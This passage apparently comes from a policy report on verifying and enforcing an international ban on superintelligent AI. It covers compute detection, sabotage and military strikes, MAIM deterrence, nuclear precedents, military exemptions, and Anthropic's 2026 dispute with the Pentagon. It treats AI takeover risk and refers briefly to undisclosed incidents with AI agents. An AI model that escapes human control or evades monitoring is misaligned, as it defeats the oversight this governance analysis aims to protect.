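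In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-depleting gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. Old refrigerators and foam could not explain the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again. The measurements pointed to eastern Asia but not to a particular country.

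Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of Bristol University and his colleagues confirmed much of this with air measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where levels of the gas jumped when the wind came from certain directions. They combined the readings with weather models and traced an extra 7,000 tonnes a year, about half of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

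The Chinese government inspected foam factories and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and returned to roughly their level before the illegal production began, according to measurements that Montzka's group published in 2021.

AI training releases nothing comparable to CFC-11. That gas does not occur in nature, so an unexplained rise meant that someone was releasing it, and the wind carried it to instruments in other countries. Training a model produces a file that may never leave the building and heat like that from any other source. No instrument on a neighbouring island could detect either. The admissions by the foam companies are a closer parallel, since people who install chips can also reveal what they did.

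The case is less encouraging about speed, because about six years passed between the first extra emissions and the article in *Nature*. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but a hidden AI project might need only months. The offenders were also private firms whose government wanted to end the scandal. Scientists could have traced the gas just as well if a government had been making it, but the factories might still be running.

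### Whether detection will get harder

The main threat to detection is that a given level of AI ability will need less equipment. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute required falls to a third each year. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per unit of electricity each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. If both trends continued, the power needed would fall almost fivefold a year. A project that needs 100 megawatts today would need less than 10 in about 18 months, and satellites begin to miss data centres below that level.

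Hidden chips wear out, which helps enforcement, but too slowly to offset better algorithms. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips and a tenth of them fail each year. After five years it would have about 59,000. At the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress, however, each would achieve as much as 243 did at the start, so the remaining chips would be about 140 times as useful as the original stock. The MIRI treaty's research restrictions would cover work on more efficient chips as well as algorithms.

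Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The model was small, but training it took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the level at which the MIRI treaty would require approval. The chips were in groups of eight, each within the treaty's limit of 16. The treaty forbids linking small groups in this way, but inspectors would have to discover the link first. Slow connections between sites still make this kind of training less efficient for the largest models.

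Inspectors benefit as the leading companies build larger sites, because a secret rival would need hundreds of thousands of chips from the same few factories. Chip production is also unlikely to spread to many more firms in the next few years. These facts make a ban easiest to verify if ASI requires enormous data centres. If it needs only a few thousand chips, the size of the leading companies' sites will not help inspectors find a secret project.

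On current evidence, an inspectorate that started soon could probably detect a project on the scale of today's leading companies, and would have a fair chance of detecting one a tenth that size. Detection would not stay this reliable for long unless algorithmic progress were slowed. The long-term success of chip controls therefore depends on monitoring research, which Scher called one of the plan's weak points in his 2025 talk.

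### How a missed project might come to light

The simplest warning would be that factories had shipped more chips than the registers and destruction certificates could account for. If the gap kept growing, somebody would be collecting the missing chips. A sudden fall in black-market prices could mean that smugglers had found a better route, or that a large buyer had stopped buying.

Regulators could also test new models. With both compute and research restricted, AI should improve slowly, so a sharp rise in ability would suggest that someone was using forbidden methods. Testing only works for models that inspectors can obtain, but they might still detect a project that kept its model secret if well-known researchers stopped publishing and nobody could say where they worked.

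If inspectors found no hidden clusters for years, the result would be difficult to interpret. They can test themselves by having a colleague hide clusters of known size and seeing how long the others take to find them. If they missed most of these, their failure to find real ones would be weak evidence that none existed. False alarms can be worse than missed clusters. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because their intelligence agencies believed it had weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

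## Acting against a country that refuses or cheats

If inspectors find a forbidden data centre in their own country, the police can close it. If it belongs to a foreign government, other states can offer that government something for stopping, punish it for continuing, or destroy the machines. States have tried all three against nuclear weapons programmes, with mixed results.

### From inducements to military strikes

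MIRI's researchers have written the most detailed plan. One version is the agreement by Scher and colleagues. Another, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The table arranges the measures in these proposals from mildest to harshest.

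| Measure | What members of the treaty would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements | Share computing capacity, technical help and monitoring costs with countries that join | Less attractive to a country with plenty of chips |
| Denial | Refuse chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, and ban imports of their AI services | Leaves them the chips they already have |
| Sanctions and diplomacy | Restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas, appeal to the UN Security Council | Slow, and some governments can endure it |
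| Sabotage | Disrupt AI development by hacking | Often causes only a delay |
| Seizure and strikes | Take or destroy chips and the buildings that house them | May start a war |

MIRI acknowledges in a post on holdouts that a country can weaken a ban without building ASI. Members have to pay to monitor it. Their own companies can move research there, a few experienced engineers could emigrate there and speed up its laboratories' work, and its firms can undercut competitors that bear the cost of monitoring. MIRI hopes to win over most such countries by offering them computing capacity for harmless uses. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, when it costs most, so that smaller countries could join cheaply later.

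Under the book's draft, members would normally refuse to supply AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that still stayed out, and would need permission to sell them even ordinary advanced chips. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or supervise banned research anywhere, and a researcher who emigrated to continue it would risk arrest.

A member suspected of cheating would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the treaty's council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes. The council would have 15 members and decide by majority, so no single country could block a decision, as one could in the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose.

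But a government would not need the council's approval to attack. It could act on "credible evidence" that someone was developing ASI, and in an emergency it could skip the milder measures. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow the other government. The council would review the attack afterwards. These are sensible limits, but one government could still start a war based on its own intelligence.

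The draft would also require a country that leaves to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and no surrender of equipment, so North Korea could leave it in 2003 and keep its reactor. But a government that had decided to build ASI would probably refuse to hand over its chips. If it kept 10,000 H100s running, they would pass 10^26 FLOP within the year.

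### Using trade to spread a national rule

A country with a strong position in the supply chain can start acting without a treaty. For example, S. 4214, Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate, would require the Commerce Secretary to stop shipments of "computing infrastructure hardware" to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The rule would cover hardware for AI data centres and for large-scale AI work elsewhere.

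The rule would cover far more than leading AI chips, because its definition includes networking equipment, storage systems and anything else with an integrated circuit. It would also apply to resale between foreign countries and to transfers within a country. That would outlaw the route many smugglers use, although customs officers would still have to find the shipments.

The condition is poorly suited to a ban on ASI, because a country could outlaw ASI and still lose access to chips because of its labour law. The United States would also be asking its customers to pass laws that it has not passed itself. The bill does not specify how similar a foreign law must be to count as comparable.

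Trade conditions of this kind can work when compliance is cheap. Since 1989, American law has restricted shrimp imports from countries that do not protect sea turtles about as well as the United States does. Many exporters told their fishermen to fit nets with escape hatches for turtles to keep access to the American market. World Trade Organization judges objected in 1998 to the way American officials applied the law, but accepted a more flexible approach in 2001.

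Withholding AI chips would put more pressure on a country than closing the American shrimp market to it, because the chips are worth much more. But it would also give every country that lost its supply a reason to finance another supplier. If a rule cut off Japan and Germany along with China, all three might buy from Huawei.

### The argument for sabotage and force

Yudkowsky made the case for military action in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, published in TIME magazine in 2023. He called for a worldwide cap on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a shooting war less than a broken ban, because he expected ASI to kill everyone, while a war would leave survivors.

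Yudkowsky and Soares expect that force would rarely be necessary. They argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that a leader who understood the danger would want a ban for his own sake. They concede that somebody might gamble if he thought ASI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and only a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The other powers would then have to threaten him, clearly and early, so that he did not mistake the threat for a bluff.

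This argument depends heavily on what leaders believe. If all governments expected advanced AI to kill them, they would hardly need threats to make them comply. But a government that put the risk at 5 per cent would see a threat as an attempt by richer countries to keep it weak, and might build its data centres underground. Force is therefore most necessary against leaders whom the argument for a ban has not persuaded, who are also the most likely to resist.

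Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that great powers would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country that alone controlled ASI could dominate all others, perhaps even disabling their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on a promise not to do so, so they would act before it built ASI.

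Their measures would start with covert interference in training runs and rise through open cyberattacks to bombing. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat that the project will fail, so it can deter a government even if nobody ever learns who did the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to agree in advance on what would trigger these measures. Their main example is a project in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

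MAIM would leave most AI development alone and is meant only to gain some years, so it is not a ban, but it could help bring one about. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would provide one. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants both a ban and deterrence. Strong countries would prohibit ASI at home, sign bilateral agreements, and back them with "credible deterrence" and control over chips instead of a global regulator.

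### Whether threats and sabotage would work

A government first has to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had let its developers use less equipment. Spies who counted chips would have missed the progress. They could also wrongly conclude that chips stockpiled for a new cloud service were the start of an attempt to build ASI.

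Mistakes of the second kind could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance each year of secretly starting a real attempt. Spies would detect an attempt 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without one. Only about 15 per cent of alarms would then be genuine, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 40 per cent.

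Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to build ASI and would exist without MAIM. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to check. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race, but it does not make the alarms more accurate, and a government that expected the process to take days would not wait to check.

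Another problem is deciding what should trigger a response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI companies improve their models step by step, and no single step seems worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a model built to write better software will usually be better at AI research too, whatever its developers intended. It also argues that the proposal is circular, because a government would need inspections to detect whether a rival had crossed the line, but could get them only by threatening to punish a crossing it could not yet detect.

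Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large clusters. A treaty would help here, because other countries can identify an unregistered cluster of 10,000 chips more reliably than automated research. But governments would then have to threaten force over a building that might only be serving customers.

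Sabotage also has a modest record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied raids on Nazi Germany's nuclear project and the cyberattacks on Iran and North Korea as precedents. The best-known weapon, the American-Israeli computer worm Stuxnet, probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Reuters reported in 2015 that a similar American attack on North Korea had failed because nobody could get the worm onto the country's isolated machines. AI developers also save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one after an attack. In two war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued, but more slowly.

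Bombs would do more damage, but they would have to destroy nearly all of a country's chips. The table shows how long the surviving chips would need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP if the country started with a million H100s, about a twentieth of the world's frontier AI chips.

| Share of chips destroyed | Chips left | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 3 days |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6 days |
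| 90% | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 9½ months |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 8 years |

In practice the surviving chips would do worse than this, because engineers would need time to move them together and find power for them. Data centres are also fragile. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to the company, and cloud services in the region failed. A single raid might stop a project for years in a small country with one large site and no way to replace its chips. A great power would be harder to stop because it has so many more targets. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

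Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage need not stop a project completely to be useful. A country that feared it would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it refused to negotiate after early, limited attacks, it would reveal its intentions. They also note that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat.

Attacking a nuclear power could provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case China's threat of sabotage would not be believable. The danger may also grow. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI may make computer networks and laboratories much harder to penetrate. If governments could no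 longer sabotage a project quietly, they would have only missiles left.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI industries and make them hard to destroy by hiding, dispersing and fortifying data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. This might well prevent a war, but a ban requires nearly the reverse, because chips scattered and hidden to protect them from bombers would also be hidden from inspectors. Mazarr can accept that because he expects ASI to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one country gains total control. If he is wrong, his strategy would leave nobody able to stop the leading country.

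### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids its members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. This ban has two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force to keep the peace. Because the Charter also forbids threats, a government might break the law just by openly promising to bomb a foreign data centre.

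The draft from If Anyone Builds It relies on Article 51 and argues that ASI would develop so fast that self-defence must include acting first. Many governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack. Some legal scholars would let a state act at its last real chance to prevent an attack, but they assume an enemy who intends to attack. A laboratory that built ASI through carelessness would have no such intent.

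Treaty members could promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, as the draft provides. The promise would not bind a country that never signed, and the UN Charter overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it. A member might arguably have consented in advance to a strike on its own soil, but it would presumably withdraw that consent once a strike seemed imminent.

The Security Council offers a firmer legal basis. A resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council authorised force in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in 2004 it ordered every country to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could prohibit ASI worldwide in the same way if all five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) allowed it. It could never act against one of those five, and seldom against a country that one of them protected.

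States sometimes use force without a good legal basis, and the consequences for them are often mild. In June 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it had bombed Iran in the collective self-defence of Israel. Many governments disagreed, but none could make it stop. If a state used force this way to enforce an AI ban, the greater harm would be to the treaty itself, because countries would be slower to let inspectors into their data centres if they thought the reports might be used to choose bombing targets.

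### What pressure and force did to nuclear programmes

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, is part of the reason, but four countries outside it have built the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and left. MIRI would like an ASI treaty to have at least as many members. By MIRI's own reasoning, that treaty could not allow even one such failure, because the notes to the book's draft describe one ASI built by a non-member as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

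Economic pressure has probably worked more often than it seems. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions has stopped countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes, so the United States has imposed sanctions mostly on the governments least likely to yield. In the 1970s, for example, it pressed South Korea not to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium. South Korea relied on American troops and loans, and it dropped the purchase.

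In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. It was the first successful air strike on a reactor; Iran had bombed Osirak the previous September but damaged it only slightly. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Israeli raid. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records and interviewed scientists, concluded in 2011 that the reactor had been poorly suited to making weapons material and that Iraq had no firm weapons programme at the time. The raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. According to Dan Reiter, also a political scientist, the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the project in 1991, so defenders of the raid can argue that it gained ten years. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have built a bomb in that time if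 Israel had left the reactor alone.

A second Israeli raid, on a reactor in Syria in 2007, went better. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the plant. The country had depended on North Korean help and could not easily replace what it lost.

Coercing North Korea would have been more dangerous, even before it had the bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months, largely because Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. The United States made a deal with North Korea instead, and North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006, and the Stockholm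 International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

Almost two decades of UN sanctions made North Korea poorer without changing its policy. Russia also weakened the sanctions in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the expert panel that reported on violations, at a time when it was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine. If an ASI treaty relied on the UN Security Council, a permanent member could likewise protect a violator in return for something it wanted.

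Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that force has worked before. Israel attacked first, and American bombers then hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a third site at Isfahan. According to an early American intelligence assessment leaked to the press, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later said the delay was closer to two years, while Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

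The strikes also left the outside world knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states and disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. It is hard to judge how far the second campaign set back the nuclear programme, because inspectors had not seen the bombed sites since the first. The return to war after eight months suggests that the 2025 strikes had not solved the problem.

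The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran weakens the case for using force. American officials estimated that it lengthened the time Iran needed to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors stayed in the country to check compliance. The agreement lasted until President Trump withdrew in 2018, after which Iran gradually broke its limits. Bombing may have achieved a similar delay, but it involved a war and left less certainty about what remained of the programme.

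A secret AI project could recover from a strike faster than a nuclear one. Iran needed years to build centrifuges, but a country that lost a data centre could copy its model from a backup drive and rent or smuggle more chips. The delay would last only as long as other states could keep the country from getting more chips.

### Where the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November, when China was also to host the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen.

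As announced, neither arrangement limits what either country may build. The incident channel could still be useful, because officials who see something alarming can ask about it before anyone plans a response. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They first agreed to limit missiles nine years later.

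The United States and China would have to lead a coalition, but neither government currently supports a ban on ASI. Trump rejected restrictions at the United Nations three days before the dialogue was announced. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai, but its purpose would be to share and coordinate AI development.

If they did agree, neither could use force to hold the other to the ban without risking nuclear war. Each would have to rely on threatening to resume its own development if the other cheated. That threat is believable because both have the chips and engineers to carry it out. It is useful only if the cheating is discovered early, since a country that discovered a rival's project a year late might not catch up.

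### If the two agreed and others did not

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They add that nobody knows how far today's best models are from ASI, so these figures don't predict when a competitor would reach it.

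Countries other than the United States and China probably already have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample and China 15 per cent. The sample covered only a minority of the world's capacity, and the shares may have changed since. But if other countries hold a tenth of the world's frontier chips, they have about two million, far more than such a run needs.

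Most of those chips are probably in countries that Washington or Beijing can influence. The Gulf states buy American weapons and chips, and Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for defence. They resemble the countries that gave up nuclear plans under pressure. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to join early, because without them the coalition could not control the supply of new chips.

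Russia would be much harder to coerce. It has nuclear weapons and a UN Security Council veto, and it has lived under heavy sanctions since 2022. But it has few advanced chips and no factory able to make them, so the coalition could contain it for some years by keeping chips out, provided China enforced the embargo along their border of more than 4,000 kilometres. India, Israel and France also have nuclear weapons, as well as capable AI researchers. If one of them refused, the coalition would have to either punish a friendly country or tolerate an exception.

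A ban led by the two largest powers could therefore probably hold for several years without everyone else, as long as ASI requires very many chips. Strikes would add little against countries that depend on the coalition and would be too dangerous against most others. The exception is a small state with one or two large sites and no powerful protector. As the number of chips needed fell, more countries could build ASI with the chips they already owned, and denying them more would stop working.

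The coalition might start to fail well before any country built ASI. Chips might reach non-members through members' ports, or companies might open research offices in nearby countries outside the treaty. Exemptions for friendly countries would do more damage, because other governments would notice them. In 2008 the United States persuaded the countries that export nuclear technology to allow nuclear trade with India, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan asked for the same exemption but did not get it.

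## Applying a ban to military and classified programmes

A government that told other countries to stop building ASI would have little credibility if its own armed forces kept building it. To stop them, a ban would first have to be worded to cover military work, and the main binding rules on AI so far exclude defence.

### Which rules bind the state itself

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. A company that sells the same system to both a defence ministry and a hospital still has to follow the Act, because the exclusion doesn't cover systems that also have civilian uses.

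The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Its Article 3 contains a broader exemption: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Countries that join may also exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law.

The British bill drafted by ControlAI, by contrast, would cover the armed forces. It states that "This Part binds the Crown" for both the ban on ASI and the rules on precursors, and the Crown here means central government, including the armed forces. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless the text says so or clearly implies it. In 2017 the Supreme Court applied this presumption when it held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind state prisons. The drafters presumably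 knew the rule, since according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* they had help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg.

However, the part of the draft on penalties and inspections has no such clause. The Ministry of Defence would break the law by building ASI, but an inspector might have no right to enter its laboratory. A fine would achieve little, because one branch of government would pay it to another. The maximum would be £18 million, as the ministry has no turnover. The offences also apply only to work done at least substantially in Britain, so ministers could probably pay for a project that took place wholly in an American laboratory.

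The draft may also forbid more military work than intended. Its precursor skills include hacking and designing weapons without meaningful human direction. If GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, improved an AI tool that breaks into foreign networks by itself, its staff could be guilty of facilitating ASI, an offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Miotti says other AI development for defence would continue, but he was describing a draft that ControlAI had shown to members of the US Congress. The British draft contains no such assurance.

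It is less clear whether the American bill covers military and classified programmes. Sanders and Casar write in both their summary and their press release in the Orlando Advocate that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy ASI. Neither document mentions the armed forces, intelligence agencies or classified work. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, and the Supreme Court applied this presumption to the Postal Service in 2019. "Entity" might include a government agency, but a judge would notice that the bill's main penalty for entities is dissolution, which nobody could impose on the Navy. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that names federal agencies.

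The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It binds governments most clearly. Each member "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" ASI and agrees not to conduct training runs above the cap. The draft contains no military exemption. Inspectors could use different methods at sites that matter to national security, but the same limits would apply. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to hand over all the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. An air force that wanted to train a model on spy-satellite images would find those terms very hard to accept.

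### When the enforcer is the likely violator

Police can overpower a company that breaks a ban, but a defence ministry would face officials from another department of the same government. In Britain, the Home Secretary would have to send inspectors into a cabinet colleague's department. In the United States, the heads of the new AI department and the Pentagon would both answer to the president, who could order either to give way. The president could also pardon anyone who broke the law on his instructions, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

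Some officials already want the state to lead the development of advanced AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, similar to the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee is meant to prepare for the technology rather than build it, but nothing in the act suggests that Congress expected the military to forgo it.

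The state already shares chips, staff and models with the companies, so it would not have to start from nothing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A month earlier, the US Army had commissioned four technology executives, including senior figures from OpenAI and Meta, as reserve officers. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has run OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia processors, each about as powerful as an H100. At the speed assumed throughout this report, a training run on Venado would reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 11 days. Los Alamos could do this without buying anything first, though there is no sign that it has tried.

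The United States could also easily fund a secret project. Its intelligence agencies received about $106 billion in 2024, and a project costing $10 billion over five years would take less than 2 per cent of that budget each year. The published budget shows little more than the total.

### Whether the armed forces should have an exemption

Supporters of an exemption first cite deterrence, arguing that a country that obeyed the ban might be unable to defend itself against a rival that secretly built ASI. This argument holds only if ASI would obey its owner. If nobody can control it, a government that built its own would add a second danger without removing the first. Most campaigners for a ban believe that control is impossible at present, so accepting an exemption on this ground would mean giving up their main argument. Deterrence is a better reason to exempt ordinary military AI, such as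 software that recognises tanks in drone footage.

Secrecy is a more practical concern, because inspectors in a classified data centre might learn which codes an intelligence agency can break or which targets an air force has chosen. No government would accept that. This is a reason to create a special inspection procedure for classified sites, but the ban can still apply to them.

The third argument is that defenders have to study what they defend against. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 recognises this by allowing germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Similarly, a government might need to test its own networks with a model that is good at hacking.

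The biological exception has caused trouble, however. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment, to see whether intelligence agencies could detect such a purchase. The CIA had also built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said that both projects were defensive and used only harmless material. Some arms-control experts thought the bomb was illegal, because the convention bans such devices even for research. In July 2001 the United States had rejected a plan for inspections under the convention, partly to protect biodefence secrets, so other countries had to rely on its own account of what it was doing.

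The main argument against an exemption is that work on ASI would move into military and classified programmes instead of ending. Companies that stopped developing ASI would have surplus chips, and their specialists would need jobs. If the defence ministry were the only lawful buyer, it could hire the best teams cheaply and continue the work in secret. Outsiders learned of the summer's incidents with AI agents because OpenAI, Anthropic and one of the victims, the AI platform Hugging Face, disclosed them. A classified laboratory would normally not tell anyone outside the government about a similar failure.

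Exempting military ASI would therefore defeat most of the ban's purpose. A ban could exempt less capable military AI, but someone would have to define the limit and verify that programmes stay within it.

### Between a full ban and a full exemption

| Rule for the armed forces | What they could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted uses | Translate documents, analyse images, guide drones | Officials can describe a general model as one of these |
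| The civilian compute cap, with secret inspections | Train any model below the cap | The cap permits more capable models every year |
| One licensed site for defensive research | Study dangerous models with a fixed number of chips | Defensive and offensive research look alike |
| Temporary waivers | Exceed a limit for a set period | Renewal can become routine |

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a good precedent for the licensed site. It lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical or protective purposes, which is enough to test gas masks but far too little to supply an army. Apart from small amounts for certain purposes, the country must make these chemicals at a single declared site, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres.

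An AI law could set a similar limit on the number of chips. A defensive laboratory with 500 H100s could run and test almost any existing model. It would need almost 16 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but about two months for one of 10^24, so the law would still need to cap its training runs.

The most promising option is probably to combine this laboratory with the ordinary compute cap for all other military work. Inspectors could check both by counting chips and operations, without knowing what any model was for. A list of permitted uses would require them to understand each secret project, which the military would want to prevent.

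### How the Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits

A company that holds a model's weights and employs its engineers could in principle refuse to help a government break a ban. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 shows how refusing a government can harm a company.

The Pentagon was using Anthropic's models on classified networks under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It then demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts, or to force it to supply the military under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because one treated the model as a danger to national security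 and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label, which officials had previously reserved for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It accepted lawful use in general but said its contract contained similar limits. According to press reports, American forces still used Anthropic's model in the attack on Iran that began the next day, which suggests they could not quickly replace it.

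The company sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended both the president's order and the label. She found that the government had probably been punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. But Hegseth had also applied the label under a second law, and only an appeals court in Washington can review its use under that law. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the second label while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. Both rulings were provisional, but unless a later decision has replaced them, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under the second law but not the first.

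Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about a ban on development. Anthropic was also defending its own contract terms. A statutory ban would put a company in a stronger position, because its managers could say that they would go to prison if they complied. But the Pentagon found another supplier on the day Anthropic refused. A supplier's refusal can stop a military project only if every capable rival also refuses and the government cannot do the work itself.

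### American bills and an unwritten understanding with China

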